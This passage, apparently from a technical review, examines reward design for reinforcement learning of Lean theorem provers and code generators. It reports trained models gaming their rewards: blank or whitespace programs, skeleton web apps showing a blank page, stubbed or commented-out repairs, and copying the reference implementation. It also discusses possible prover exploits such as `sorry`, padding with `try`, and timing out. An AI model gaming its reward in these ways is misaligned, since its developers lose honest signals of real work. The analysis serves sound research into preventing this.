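APRIL probably understates both problems for the long proofs that provers often write. Its original proofs average 14 lines, and only 28.6% contain a `have` step. Those that human experts wrote for the NuminaMath-Lean collection average 51 lines and about nine `have` steps, so each can more easily contain several errors.

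The EPFL dataset is much larger. It has 4.84 million programs checked with Lean 4.15.0, of which about 2.7 million (55.2%) failed. But the annotations stop at the first line with an error, so the data can't show how many errors usually follow. Sorting the messages by type would also be difficult, since the named errors in The Lean Language Reference were introduced in version 4.22.0 or later.

A careless rule for sorting errors by wording could give different weights to two messages that describe the same problem. In one EPFL example, a proof supplies a set where Lean requires an ideal, a special kind of set in algebra. Lean reports an "application type mismatch" because of the notation in the proof, while the researchers' model predicted a plain "type mismatch" for the same conflict.

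The closest evidence about location is a test of how well this model predicts Lean's annotations, which include goals as well as errors. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.969 on 1,002 accepted proofs and 0.623 on 1,002 rejected ones. Requiring each annotation to be in the right place lowered the score on rejected proofs only to 0.621, so the main difficulty was predicting the annotations' content. The researchers suggest that failures are hard to predict because many kinds are rare and varied. If so, a handful of error types with fixed weights would describe them only crudely.

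Both datasets could support better measurements. Someone could rerun the EPFL programs and keep every error. APRIL's tactic swaps would allow a more direct test, because the researchers recorded where they made each swap. Undoing the swaps one at a time would show how often the error count rises after a genuine correction.

### What a count can measure

The checker can report more errors than a proof has mistakes, or fewer. The `left` version has one error and four wrong lines, while the proof with the typo has three errors and one wrong line. So the error counts of two proofs of the same theorem are weak evidence of which is closer to completion.

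The count is more useful for comparing two versions of the same proof. If the blocks stay the same, Lean reaches all of them in both versions, and one error disappears without a new one appearing, the edit has probably fixed something. Even then, the model may have fixed a step that the final proof doesn't need.

Counting only independent errors would help with cascades. A program could count each unknown name once, reducing the typo example from three errors to one. Other errors are harder to classify. Three `nlinarith` failures with the same message might come from one false intermediate fact or from three separate problems, and the only sure way to find out is to fix one and run Lean again. More importantly, merging errors doesn't help with masking. The `left` version would still have one error and the `refine` version three, because no rule applied to the error list can recover errors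 that Lean never reported.

Scoring by block is more promising for handling masking, provided that blocks Lean never reached count as failures. In the first example, the three bullets and the main block around them make four blocks. The `left` version passes none, while the `refine` version passes one because its main block now runs to the end. Each corrected bullet adds another, so the score rises with every edit. The scoring program would need a list of the tactics Lean ran, which Lean can provide. Kim and Yun already use something similar to reward individual tactics.

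Cascading errors still distort block scores, since the typo makes three of the four blocks fail. The scores also depend on how the model divides the proof. A proof with nine easy blocks and one impossible block scores 90%, while a proof with two blocks, one of which needs a small correction, scores 50%. Block scores are therefore much better suited to comparing revisions of one proof than to ranking the different proofs in a GRPO group.

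## What happened when code generators were rewarded for compiling?

No published Lean prover seems to have trained on an error count, but in 2022 researchers were already rewarding code generators for code that compiled. A compiler turns source code into something a computer can run, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Code that compiles can still do the wrong thing, so this reward gives partial credit. The early experiments used models that solved only one or two percent of hard programming problems, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. But newer models have used the same exploits found in those experiments.

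### CompCoder and the blank program

In *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained CompCoder to complete Python functions. They removed the last 25 tokens of each function and had the model write a new ending. The model earned +1 if the completed function compiled and −1 if it didn't. The share that compiled rose from 46.84% to 94.48%. Edit similarity, which is higher when fewer characters must change to match the original code, barely changed, from 64.47 to 64.53.

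The reward produced only part of this gain. CompCoder also trains a classifier to predict which code will compile. With the reward alone, 76.48% of the functions compiled. Training the classifier alongside the model raised this to 83.14%, and using it to pick the best of several candidates gave the final 94.48%.

The compiling requirement was also weaker than it sounds. The researchers used a Python module that checks whether text is valid Python without running it, so a function that calls something nonexistent still passes.

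A blank string also compiles, so in a second task, where the model wrote a whole function from a description, it could earn the full reward by writing only spaces. In the completion task, if the code before the gap already compiled, the model could earn the reward without completing anything. Wang, Wang and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning "is good at making use of this", and added three defences.

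The main one is a KL penalty, which charges the model for drifting away from how it wrote before reinforcement learning. If ρ is the probability that the original model gives to an answer and π is the probability that the model in training gives to it, the reward r becomes

r − β log(π / ρ)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model would write a blank answer once in a million tries, and the new model writes one half the time. The logarithm is then about 13.1. With β = 0.1 (a value picked for illustration), the blank answer's reward falls from +1 to −0.31. If the probabilities of ordinary answers haven't changed, this is worse than writing code that compiles but still better than writing code that doesn't, which earns −1. With β = 0.2 the blank answer gets −1.62, and a failed attempt becomes the better choice. So the penalty only removes the incentive to write blank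 answers if it is strong enough.

The researchers also used two simpler defences. They set a minimum length of 25 tokens for filling in 25 missing tokens and 96 for writing a whole function, and they counted any answer made only of whitespace as a failure. These rules block the exploits they had noticed, but a long run of `pass` statements, which do nothing in Python, would satisfy both rules and compile, and only the KL penalty would discourage it.

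CompCoder's evaluation didn't check whether the code did what it should. The researchers acknowledge that compiling does not guarantee correctness, and they leave testing for future work.

### The four-level scale

*CodeRL* (2022) and its successor PPOCoder used unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers. *CodeRL* introduced a four-level reward scale, and Shojaee, Jain and colleagues kept it for PPOCoder in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

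| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program doesn't compile | −1 |
| It compiles but crashes when run | −0.6 |
| It runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
| It passes every test | +1 |

This is a stage reward like the five-stage one for Lean proofs. Grading by stage instead of counting errors makes sense here because a crashing Python program normally reports only the error that stopped it.

For tasks without tests, PPOCoder used a reward of +1 for code that compiled and −1 for code that didn't. On the same kind of 25-token completion task that CompCoder used, the compilation rate rose from 52.14% to 97.68%, while the share of completions identical to the original code went from 42.61% to 42.63%. Of the 5,000 test functions, about 2,280 more compiled and one more matched the original. A completion can be correct without matching the original, so correctness may have risen too, but these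 results give no evidence that it did.

Shojaee and colleagues argue that the model can't have been writing trivial code, because that would have lowered its similarity to the originals. That seems right, although their reward also included points for resembling a correct program in structure and data flow, and a KL penalty. When they tested the parts separately on translating Java into Python, they described the gain from the compiler's signal alone as minor. Adding the points for similar structure helped further, and the KL penalty markedly improved the compilation rate.

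### Credit for some of the tests

The four-level scale gives −0.3 to a program that fails one test out of twenty and to a program that fails all twenty. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, added a term that depends on the share of tests passed:

R = −0.3 + 1.3 × (tests passed / total tests)

The formula gives −0.3 to a program that passes no tests and 1 to one that passes all of them, which matches the scale at both ends. A program that passes half the tests gets 0.35.

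More recent studies suggest that this kind of credit mainly helps at the start of training. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares it with a binary reward and finds that the graded reward speeds up early learning but doesn't raise the final ceiling. The graded reward was slightly better when the model had one try at each problem and worse when it had many. The models trained under the two rewards also solved nearly the same training problems, differing on only 97. This makes it less likely that graded rewards let a model solve problems it could never solve before.

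*Beyond Binary* (2026) reports more mixed results. Plain credit for the share of tests passed beat standard GRPO on two of five measures and did worse on the other three. A version that gave harder tests more weight and normalized the result beat standard GRPO on all five. On a set of competition problems, for instance, standard GRPO scored 31.61, plain credit 29.41 and the weighted version 37.62. Whether partial credit helps can therefore depend on the details of the scoring rule.

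### Penalties by error type

RLTF also penalized the line where a program went wrong. For most Python errors, such as an undefined name or a division by zero, it penalized only the reported line. For timeouts and runaway recursion, it penalized the whole program because no single line was clearly at fault. It applied no line penalty for bad indentation or unclosed triple quotes because their causes were too hard to locate.

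Every other kind of error got the same −0.3, so the type of error determined only where the penalty applied. This avoids having to invent a separate weight for each type. The training program then scaled the penalty up so that a short line counted as much as a whole program. If a program has 200 tokens and the faulty line has 10, each token on that line gets 20 times the usual penalty. This could seriously harm training if the reported line isn't the one that caused the error.

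Liu, Zhu and colleagues added the terms one at a time and tested the model on 5,000 programming problems.

| Training signal | Solved in one try | Solved within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating correct programs only | 1.30% | 17.80% |
| Plus the four-level scale | 1.37% | 18.31% |
| Plus line penalties | 1.41% | 19.32% |
| Plus credit for the share of tests passed | 1.45% | 19.92% |

Each step helped, but the one-try gains were tiny. The line penalties added 0.04 percentage points, or about two problems. Removing the four-level scale from the full system lowered the one-try score to 1.38%. The scale also rewards success, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of grading failures.

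The researchers also looked at how a larger model's outputs changed. Fewer programs crashed or failed to compile and more passed, but the share that ran and gave wrong answers also rose. They conclude that their method is better at fixing compile and runtime errors than mistakes in a program's logic.

Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *FALCON*, let the weights come from data. Their penalty is

R = −(N₁P₁ + N₂P₂ + … + NₙPₙ)

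where N₁ is the number of errors of the first type on the current task and P₁ is that type's share of all the errors in the system's long-term records. Suppose that 60% of past errors were syntax errors, 30% were undefined names and 10% were bad list positions. Two undefined names and one bad list position then cost 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7.

This is the error-type reward from earlier, with each error type weighted by its frequency. The developer doesn't have to choose weights by hand, but a common error isn't necessarily a serious one. In this example, a missing bracket is penalized six times as heavily as a bad list position, even if the bracket is the program's only mistake. The weights also shift as the model learns, because when one type of error becomes rarer in the records, the others make up a larger share.

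FALCON outperformed the earlier systems in its own comparison, but we can't tell whether this penalty contributed. The researchers removed the long-term and short-term memories as whole components and never tested the penalty separately.

### Does a reward for compiling help when correctness is also rewarded?

Two experiments from 2026 come close to isolating the effect of giving failed programs graded rewards. Both used GRPO with groups of eight and much stronger models than the early work did.

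In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write fast programs in six languages. An answer with no usable program got −0.05, one that didn't compile got 0, one that crashed got 0.05 and one that gave wrong output got 0.10. A correct program got at least 0.15, and more if it was fast, so a failed program could never outscore a correct one. However, when every program in a group fails, GRPO still magnifies the small differences between their rewards.

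They then measured the share of 306 test tasks on which the model wrote a correct program.

| Reward | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 11.11% |
| Full reward | 54.58% |
| Without graded failures | 39.54% |
| Without the bonus for beating a basic program's speed | 40.52% |
| Without the bonus for matching an expert's speed | 39.87% |
| Binary reward for correctness | 50.00% |

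Removing the grading of failures lowered the score by 15 percentage points, but the binary reward, which doesn't grade failures either, came within 5 points (14 tasks) of the full reward. Removing either speed bonus lowered the score by about 14 points, even though those bonuses only go to programs that are already correct. The value of the individual parts doesn't easily explain this pattern, and variation between training runs seems at least as likely an explanation. Jing and colleagues trained every version with the same single random seed, and they say the results can't establish that any component is necessary.

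The second experiment, in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026), trained a model to repair real software that had stopped compiling. A repair earned 0 if the code still didn't compile, 0.5 if it compiled but didn't properly fix the problem, and 1 if it compiled and properly fixed the problem. Another language model judged the fix by comparing it with a developer's. Partway through training, the researchers split the run in two and removed the 0.5 level from one branch. The branch with three levels ended at 48.0% correct and the binary branch at 47.5%, a difference of two repairs out of 400.

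The three-level branch compiled slightly more often and ended more of its runs normally, which the researchers take as evidence that the middle level makes training more stable. But both branches had trained with that level before the split, so the experiment can't show whether partial credit helps at the beginning of training, when the work on test scores suggests it matters most.

Other recent results are harder to use. *Option-GRPO* (2026) tests models on writing code for unfamiliar software libraries. It reports 34.2% of tasks solved with a binary reward and 61.4% with a layered one, but the layered reward also includes terms for quality and consistency.

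In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) wanted to help a model that almost never passed any tests. In their benchmark, about a quarter of failed programs printed nothing, often because the model had left out a print statement. Their score for how well a program works starts at 0.2 for valid syntax, rises to 0.4 if the program runs without crashing and to 0.6 if it prints anything, and the remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. A program that computes the right answer but doesn't print it therefore gets 0.4, less than the 0.6 for one that ignores the problem and prints a zero.

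The pilot used only 20 problems. After training, 60% of the model's programs had valid syntax, up from 45%, and the model passed at least one test on one problem, up from none. Two other reinforcement learning runs ended with valid syntax on only 15% and 25% of problems, worse than the starting model. The researchers left a comparison of partial credit with a binary reward to future work. They studied the case that matters most for hard theorems, but progress on one problem is weak evidence.

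### What happens when correctness isn't rewarded

The evidence of harm is much clearer. Li, Su and colleagues also trained a version that earned 1 for any repair that compiled and 0 otherwise. The compilation rate rose sharply early on and then fell back, while the share of correct repairs stagnated or dropped slightly. They point out that this reward gives a real fix the same score as commenting out the faulty code, replacing it with a stub or making a function return immediately.

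Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, found a problem like CompCoder's blank string. They trained a small model to write web apps, and in one run the reward came only from a compiler and a linter, a tool that checks code for likely mistakes. The linter's part of the reward fell by 0.5 for each fatal error, 0.1 for each ordinary error and 0.02 for each warning. The share of apps that compiled rose to about 74%, but the model had learned to write a minimal skeleton that displayed a blank page. They fixed this by adding a language model that read the code and judged whether it did the task.

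This is the closest published case to an error-count reward going wrong. The model didn't need an obscure bug to exploit the reward, because a linter finds few problems in code with very little in it.

Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always solve this, because the easier parts of the reward can still dominate. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) tracks each part of several combined rewards during training. The totals rise as more parts are added, but mostly because of the easy ones. The part based on tests stays low and noisy.

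Models are also most likely to exploit the reward when the task is too hard for them. *Kevin* (2025) describes a small model that was trained to write code for graphics processors and instead copied or called the existing implementation it was supposed to replace. When every genuine attempt fails, these exploits may be the only attempts with a positive reward, and normalizing the advantages then strongly reinforces them. A stronger starting model and stricter checks helped.

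### What carries over to provers

Li, Su and colleagues call a signal weak when it checks for something necessary but not sufficient for success. Compiling is a weak signal for a program, which must still pass its tests. Lean both compiles programs and checks proofs, but its acceptance of a proof of a fixed theorem isn't a weak signal, because that acceptance is the whole goal.

A proof that compiles is normally correct, with two main exceptions. If the training program accepts `sorry`, that one word will pass as a proof of any theorem, with a warning. If the model can change the theorem, it can prove an easier one. A developer can rule out both by supplying the statement and checking which axioms the proof depends on. Programmers have no equally complete check, because even a large test suite covers only some of the possible inputs.

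The failures of compile-only rewards are therefore evidence about rewarding the stages before acceptance, not evidence against the usual binary reward for provers. The table gives a rough correspondence.

| Check on a program | Closest check on a Lean proof |
|---|---|
| The text is valid Python | The text parses |
| A compiler for a language like Java accepts it | Names exist and terms have the right types |
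| It runs without crashing | Every tactic runs, though goals may remain open |
| It passes every test | Lean accepts the proof |

CompCoder's reward belongs in the first row, so its jump in compilation rate is comparable to teaching a prover to write Lean that parses. This would help a prover that often makes syntax errors, but not do much to help it find the right argument. The third row is more worrying because a proof can reach it while attempting almost nothing, just as an empty file can pass a compiler and a linter.

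Credit for the share of tests passed looks like a better model for provers, with closed goals in place of passed tests. But someone else writes the tests, and the code generator can't remove the ones it fails or add easy ones. A prover usually chooses its own intermediate steps, so it also chooses what gets scored. The encouraging results with weighted tests in *Beyond Binary* therefore apply best to proofs with a fixed outline, where the developer supplies the intermediate statements and the prover can only fill in their proofs.

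Some of CompCoder's defences suit theorem provers better than others. A KL penalty works the same way for proofs as for programs, and the ban on blank answers could become a ban on `sorry`. A minimum length would be a mistake, because many correct Lean proofs are a single line, and a model could reach the minimum by adding tactics that do nothing.

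## Does credit for the steps before the first error make provers better?

Kim and Yun's tactic scores for a failed proof depend only on where the first error is, not on how many errors there are or what kind they are. Provers trained with these scores did slightly better than provers trained on Lean's verdict alone. But a version that ignored the errors did about as well on one of the two test sets, so much of the gain probably has another cause.

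### How the method scores a tactic

The training program splits each proof into its tactics, in the order in which the model wrote them, and checks which ones contain errors. Each tactic then gets a score φ:

- 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof
- −0.05 if Lean rejects the proof and the tactic comes before the first error
- −0.1 if Lean rejects the proof and the tactic contains the first error or comes after it

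The last line is the first-error rule. It gives a tactic −0.1 if something earlier failed, even if Lean ran that tactic without an error. Kim and Yun argue that the model writes from left to right and can't go back, so anything it writes after a mistake belongs to a proof that can no longer succeed.

That is true of the proof as a whole, but the later tactics may still be worth learning. If a proof splits its goal into three bullets and only the first is wrong, the tactics in the other two would appear unchanged in the finished proof, yet the rule penalizes them as heavily as the mistake. The rule does reduce some of the problems with error counts. Cascades matter less because errors after the first don't change the credit, and masking matters less because tactics that Lean never reached are no longer counted as sound.

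The program then subtracts a baseline p, the share of proofs in the group that Lean accepted. It adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only on the first token of each tactic:

A = A_GRPO + (φ − p) on the first token of a tactic

A = A_GRPO on every other token

The first token is usually the start of the tactic's name, such as `apply` or `have`, so the extra reward falls where the model chooses its next tactic. The program doesn't divide φ − p by a standard deviation, so a small penalty stays small when every attempt fails. This avoids the scaling problem that affects error counts in standard GRPO.

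### A failed proof with five tactics

Suppose a proof has five tactics and the third fails. The proof is in a group of four, as in Kim and Yun's experiments. The table shows the advantages for the failed proof when Lean accepts one of the other three proofs and when all four fail.

| Part of the failed proof | Score φ | Advantage, one other proof accepted | Advantage, all four fail |
|---|---|---|---|
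| First token of tactics 1 and 2 | −0.05 | −0.58 − 0.30 = −0.88 | −0.05 |
| First token of tactic 3 | −0.1 | −0.58 − 0.35 = −0.93 | −0.1 |
| First token of tactics 4 and 5 | −0.1 | −0.58 − 0.35 = −0.93 | −0.1 |
| All other tokens | none | −0.58 | 0 |

The first two tactics have a negative advantage in both cases, so training makes them less likely, though by slightly less than the tactic that failed.

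When the group contains a success, the error information is also a small part of the total. The sound and faulty tactics differ by 0.05, while every tactic in the failed proof loses at least 0.30 compared with standard GRPO. In the accepted proof, each tactic's first token gains 0.75 and reaches +2.48. So most of what the method adds here is Lean's verdict on the whole proof, counted a second time on the tactic names. That could help a prover even if knowing the position of the error didn't.

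When all four proofs fail, only the position of the first error distinguishes one tactic from another. The model then gets a weak update, whereas standard GRPO would give none.

### Results against the verdict alone

Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers, STP-Lean and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, on 10,000 examples from STP, a collection of 3.26 million Lean proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 first needed extra supervised training on 500,000 STP proofs because it wrote poor proofs during reinforcement learning. Both provers wrote Lean without first reasoning in words, and each answer was limited to 1,024 tokens.

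The tests were miniF2F and ProofNet, a set of problems from undergraduate textbooks. The table shows the percentage of problems each prover solved within 32 or 64 tries, with standard deviations.

| Prover and reward | miniF2F, 32 tries | miniF2F, 64 tries | ProofNet, 32 tries | ProofNet, 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, no reinforcement learning | 55.9 ± 0.2 | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 17.2 ± 0 | 19.1 ± 0.4 |
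| STP-Lean, verdict only | 55.7 ± 1.0 | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 17.4 ± 0.6 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| STP-Lean, verdict and tactic scores | 57.1 ± 0.8 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 18.6 ± 0.3 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| DeepSeek, no reinforcement learning | 54.9 ± 0.7 | 57.2 ± 0.2 | 16.8 ± 0.3 | 17.7 ± 0 |
| DeepSeek, verdict only | 55.3 ± 0.4 | 57.4 ± 0.4 | 16.8 ± 0.8 | 17.6 ± 0.8 |
| DeepSeek, verdict and tactic scores | 56.3 ± 0.6 | 57.8 ± 0.4 | 17.6 ± 0.8 | 18.5 ± 0.3 |

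Kim and Yun highlight a gain of 2.5 percentage points for STP-Lean on miniF2F with 64 tries. That gain is over the model without reinforcement learning, and training on the verdict alone already gives 1.2 of those points. Training with the tactic scores did better than training on the verdict alone in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. The gains ranged from 0.4 to 1.4 points, which is at most three or four problems.

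The consistent direction is encouraging, but the eight comparisons come from only two provers. The standard deviations also seem to come from repeatedly testing the final version of each prover, so they would reflect luck in sampling proofs but not in training. A second training run could easily move a result by a point.

The tactic scores also made the provers spread their probability over fewer options. This might hurt when provers get many tries, because variety helps then. In three of the four pairs, the gain over using the verdict alone was smaller with 64 tries than with 32. Developers often give provers hundreds or thousands of tries, but Kim and Yun didn't test that many.

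### How much of the gain comes from the errors?

Kim and Yun also trained STP-Lean with several changes to the scores. The most informative change gives every tactic in a failed proof the same score of −0.1. Lean's errors then don't affect the reward, though the program still needs the starting position of each tactic.

| Scores in a failed proof | miniF2F, 32 tries | miniF2F, 64 tries | ProofNet, 32 tries | ProofNet, 64 tries |
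|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (verdict only) | 55.7 ± 1.0 | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 17.4 ± 0.6 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| −0.1 for every tactic | 57.7 ± 0.2 | 58.7 ± 0.8 | 17.6 ± 0.6 | 18.1 ± 0.6 |
| −0.05 before the first error, −0.1 from it onward | 57.1 ± 0.8 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 18.6 ± 0.3 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| −0.05 before the first error, −0.5 from it onward | 57.0 ± 0.4 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 17.6 ± 0.3 | 18.6 ± 0.8 |
| −0.05 for sound tactics, −0.1 only for those with errors | 56.4 ± 0.9 | 58.2 ± 0.7 | 17.4 ± 0.3 | 18.3 ± 0.3 |

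On miniF2F, equal penalties and the full method each beat the verdict alone by an average of 1.4 points. Equal penalties did slightly better than the full method with 32 tries and slightly worse with 64. Since equal penalties use no information about errors, that information added nothing to the average gain on miniF2F.

On ProofNet, by contrast, the full method beat equal penalties by about one percentage point in both columns, or about two of the 186 test problems. The difference may be real, since ProofNet is much harder for these provers and more of their attempts fail, but two problems are weak evidence.

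Raising the heavier penalty from −0.1 to −0.5 made the difference between the two penalties nine times as large, but miniF2F scores barely changed and ProofNet scores fell slightly. If the position of the error explained most of the gain, the larger difference would probably have changed the scores more.

Dropping the first-error rule, so that only the tactics with errors get −0.1, lowered all four scores by 0.7 to 1.2 points. Kim and Yun conclude that the rule is essential. But this version also did worse than equal penalties on three of the four scores. Penalizing exactly the tactics that Lean marks was no better than ignoring the marks, as one would expect if masking and cascades make the marks unreliable.

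Which tokens get the extra reward seems to matter at least as much. With 64 tries on miniF2F, the full method scored 59.2%. When Kim and Yun spread the same reward over all the tokens of a tactic, the score was 57.8%, and when they put it on the last token, it was 57.5%, both slightly below the 57.9% for the verdict alone. This fits the idea that the method works mainly by concentrating the verdict on the choice of tactic.

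Training on tactic scores without the usual GRPO advantage gave mixed results. STP-Lean solved 56.8% of miniF2F within 64 tries, less than with training on the verdict alone, while DeepSeek solved 57.8%, the same as with the full method. On ProofNet, DeepSeek's results were identical to those from training on the verdict alone. This version still uses the verdict, because every tactic in an accepted proof gets a score of 1.

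Repeating the equal-penalty run and the full method with several random seeds would settle much of this. Each run took less than a day on four graphics processors, so the repeats would need fairly little compute.

### Does penalizing every step favour short failures?

Since every tactic in a failed proof has a negative score, a model might learn to fail quickly. A proof with 20 tactics that fails only on the last one has a total score of −1.05, while a proof whose only tactic fails has −0.1.

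Kim and Yun's training objective averages over the tokens in each proof, which changes the comparison. If every tactic has ten tokens, the long proof loses about 0.005 per token and the short one 0.01, so the near miss does better, as it should.

A subtler incentive remains. The end of a proof is not the start of a tactic, so it never gets a penalty of its own. When all four proofs in a group fail, training makes every tactic the model started a little less likely, and makes the alternatives at that point more likely, including stopping. The baseline doesn't correct for this. If every failed tactic loses d, and all the proofs in a group are equally long, the average of φ − p is

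p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(−d − p) = −d(1 − p)

This is negative unless every proof succeeds, and most negative when every proof fails. So on hard theorems, it slightly but steadily discourages the prover from writing another tactic.

Among ordinary failures, a proof with just one harmless tactic probably gets the smallest penalty. If the only error is that goals remain at the end of the proof, no tactic contains the error, and the one tactic gets −0.05. A timeout is penalized even less. Kim and Yun stop Lean after 15 seconds and set both the verdict and the tactic scores to zero, so in a group with no success, a proof that times out gets no penalty. They tried limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds and found 15 the best overall, but these tests don't show whether the model learned to time out.

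The average proof length stayed stable during training under all the rewards, which is the best evidence against a drift towards short failed proofs. Kim and Yun report this to show that the gains don't come from longer proofs. It isn't conclusive, because failed proofs could have become shorter while successful ones became longer. Groups without a success may also have been fairly rare, because the training examples came from a collection of theorems with known proofs. On theorems that the model almost never proves, these small penalties would be nearly the whole training signal, so a long run might produce the drift.

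AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, also penalises each step, with a reward such as −1, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). When a tactic splits a goal into several, only the longest branch counts towards the total. This penalty applies to successful proofs too, so it favours shorter ones, whereas Kim and Yun's penalties apply only to failures.

The incentive would be stronger if each tactic's score included the scores of all the tactics after it, as is common in reinforcement learning. In the five-tactic example, the opening tactic would get −0.4 and the last one −0.1, so a sound step would get the largest penalty. In a successful proof, the opening tactic would get more credit the longer the proof was. Kim and Yun tried a version of this and found training unstable. The resulting prover solved 57.5% of miniF2F within 64 tries, slightly less than one trained on the verdict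 alone.

*Stop Summation* (2025) reports a worse outcome for reasoning in ordinary language, where adding up the scores of later steps made training collapse almost from the start. To fix this, it uses the lowest score among the current and later steps. With Kim and Yun's scores, this rule would give every tactic in a proof with an error −0.1, including those before the first error, just as the equal-penalty version does.

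### Sound steps that lead nowhere

A tactic without an error can still be useless. Kim and Yun give the example of a 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad problem that asks for every function f on the integers satisfying f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). Their trained prover substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on integers. `omega` failed because it can't do the reasoning about an unknown function that the problem needs. The nine substitutions were valid and got the lighter penalty, although the approach could not have solved the problem.

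Ideally, a step's score would reflect how much the step changed the chance of finishing the proof. Kim and Yun use this idea to explain their scores. Suppose a proof needs five tactics and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. The chance of finishing is 0.59 at the start, 0.66 after one correct tactic and 0.73 after two, and it falls to zero if the third tactic fails.

| Tactic | Change in the chance of success | Kim and Yun's score |
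|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.07 | −0.05 |
| 2 | +0.07 | −0.05 |
| 3 (fails) | −0.73 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.1 |

The scores rank sound tactics above the one that failed, as the ideal does, but they have the wrong sign before the error and also penalize the tactics after it. Potential-based shaping rewards each step by the change in a fixed measure of progress. These changes add up to the difference between the start and the end, so a model can't gain by taking a detour, and the best strategy stays the same. Kim and Yun acknowledge that their scores lack this guarantee. The same opening tactic gets 1 in a proof that succeeds and −0.05 in one that fails, so its score depends on what the model writes later.

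A positive reward for the steps before the first error would be closer to the ideal. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on reasoning in ordinary language. It used a trained model to find the first mistake, rewarded the steps before it and penalized only what came after. This beat rewarding the final answer alone on several benchmarks. Lean could locate the first error without a trained model. But Lean tactics that run and achieve nothing are very easy to write, so a prover could collect the reward by padding the start of its proofs. Wrapping a doubtful tactic in `try`, which ignores its failure, would also move the first error later. Kim and Yun's negative scores at least penalize padding when the proof fails.

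Rajaee and colleagues found in one experiment that a prover can suggest more valid tactics yet prove fewer theorems. They trained their step-by-step prover on pairs of tactics, one that Lean accepted and one that Lean rejected, and updated the pairs as the model changed. The share of valid tactics among its top eight suggestions rose from 40.8% to 44.8%, but the share of theorems it proved fell from 52.8% to about 51%. With pairs collected in advance, it proved only 31% to 36% of theorems. The researchers suspect that the model learned an accidental link between a tactic's length and its validity.

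They then switched to GRPO and a reward that also depended on the number of open goals. Valid tactics rose to 51.0% and proved theorems to 53.2%. Because the training method and the reward changed together, it's unclear how much the goal count helped. The gain over the original model was under half a point, but the prover needed up to 20% less time to prove the same number of theorems.

Their formula shows how hard it is to measure progress by counting goals. If a valid tactic reduces the number of goals by x, its reward is

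2 ln(1 + e^(x/2))

and a rejected tactic gets 0. A tactic that closes one goal gets 1.95 and one that leaves the count unchanged gets 1.39. A tactic like `constructor`, which splits one goal into two, gets only 0.95, even when splitting the goal is the right move. The model looks just one step ahead, so the reward can't include what the split makes possible. Rajaee and colleagues saw more failures on theorems that need several steps, and suggest looking further ahead.

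Ji and colleagues had a similar problem with the extra reward for closing goals in Leanabell-Prover-V2, which also revises its proofs using Lean's error messages. A tactic's score can't fall below zero, so splitting a goal earns the same as doing nothing. Both this reward and the one for automatic tactics did slightly worse than a plain success-or-failure reward, but the differences were within noise.

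Ji and colleagues graded only successful proofs. They also chose theorems that the model had proved in one to four of eight tries, and sampled 24 attempts at each. Even for a theorem proved in only one of eight tries, all 24 attempts would fail only about 4% of the time. So the experiment suggests that judging the style of a successful proof adds little, but it hardly tests graded rewards on the theorems for which people want them.

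Ji and colleagues' results hint at why the question may matter more for stronger provers. The same selection left 3,800 theorems for the weaker of their two starting models and only 1,700 for the stronger one, which ordinary reinforcement learning without Lean's errors did not improve. They attribute this to a shortage of theorems that the model sometimes proves and sometimes doesn't. Credit for partial progress is one possible way to use the theorems it never proves.

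### Ending the attempt at the first error

*Peano Player* (2026) takes the first-error rule much further by ending the attempt at the first failed tactic. Its prover writes one tactic at a time and sees the updated goals after each one. Closing the proof earns a reward, and a failed tactic brings a penalty of the same size. No steps follow the first error, so masking and cascades can't affect the reward.

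The experiments use equations about the natural numbers, with a generator that produces unlimited provable theorems at a chosen difficulty. Showing the prover the current goals and penalizing it for failed tactics each raised the share of theorems it proved. With both changes, that share was more than four times that of the strongest alternative, and ten times at the hardest level. These gains are far larger than Kim and Yun's, but they come from both changes combined, and Kim and Yun's prover writes a whole proof at once, so it isn't shown the intermediate goals.

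Such a large penalty could also make a prover too cautious. If every attempt ends in either a proof, worth 1, or a failed tactic, worth −1, a prover that succeeds with probability s has an average return of s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1. If each tactic works 95% of the time, a ten-tactic proof succeeds about 60% of the time, for an average return of +0.20. A twenty-tactic proof succeeds about 36% of the time, for an average return of −0.28. A prover that could rewrite a term back and forth until time ran out would do better than by attempting the longer proof, unless running out of time carried the same penalty as a failed tactic. The tenfold gain on the hardest theorems suggests that this didn't happen in the Peano setting.

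Larger provers work with far more tactics and theorems, so they have many more ways to fail. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), for example, describes a system that proves properties of an operating system in Isabelle, another proof assistant. On 241 theorems that it never proved, the system tried 7.77 million tactics, and 69.8% of them raised an error. If tactics failed independently at that rate, only about 3% of attempts would get through three tactics, and one in 400 would get through five.

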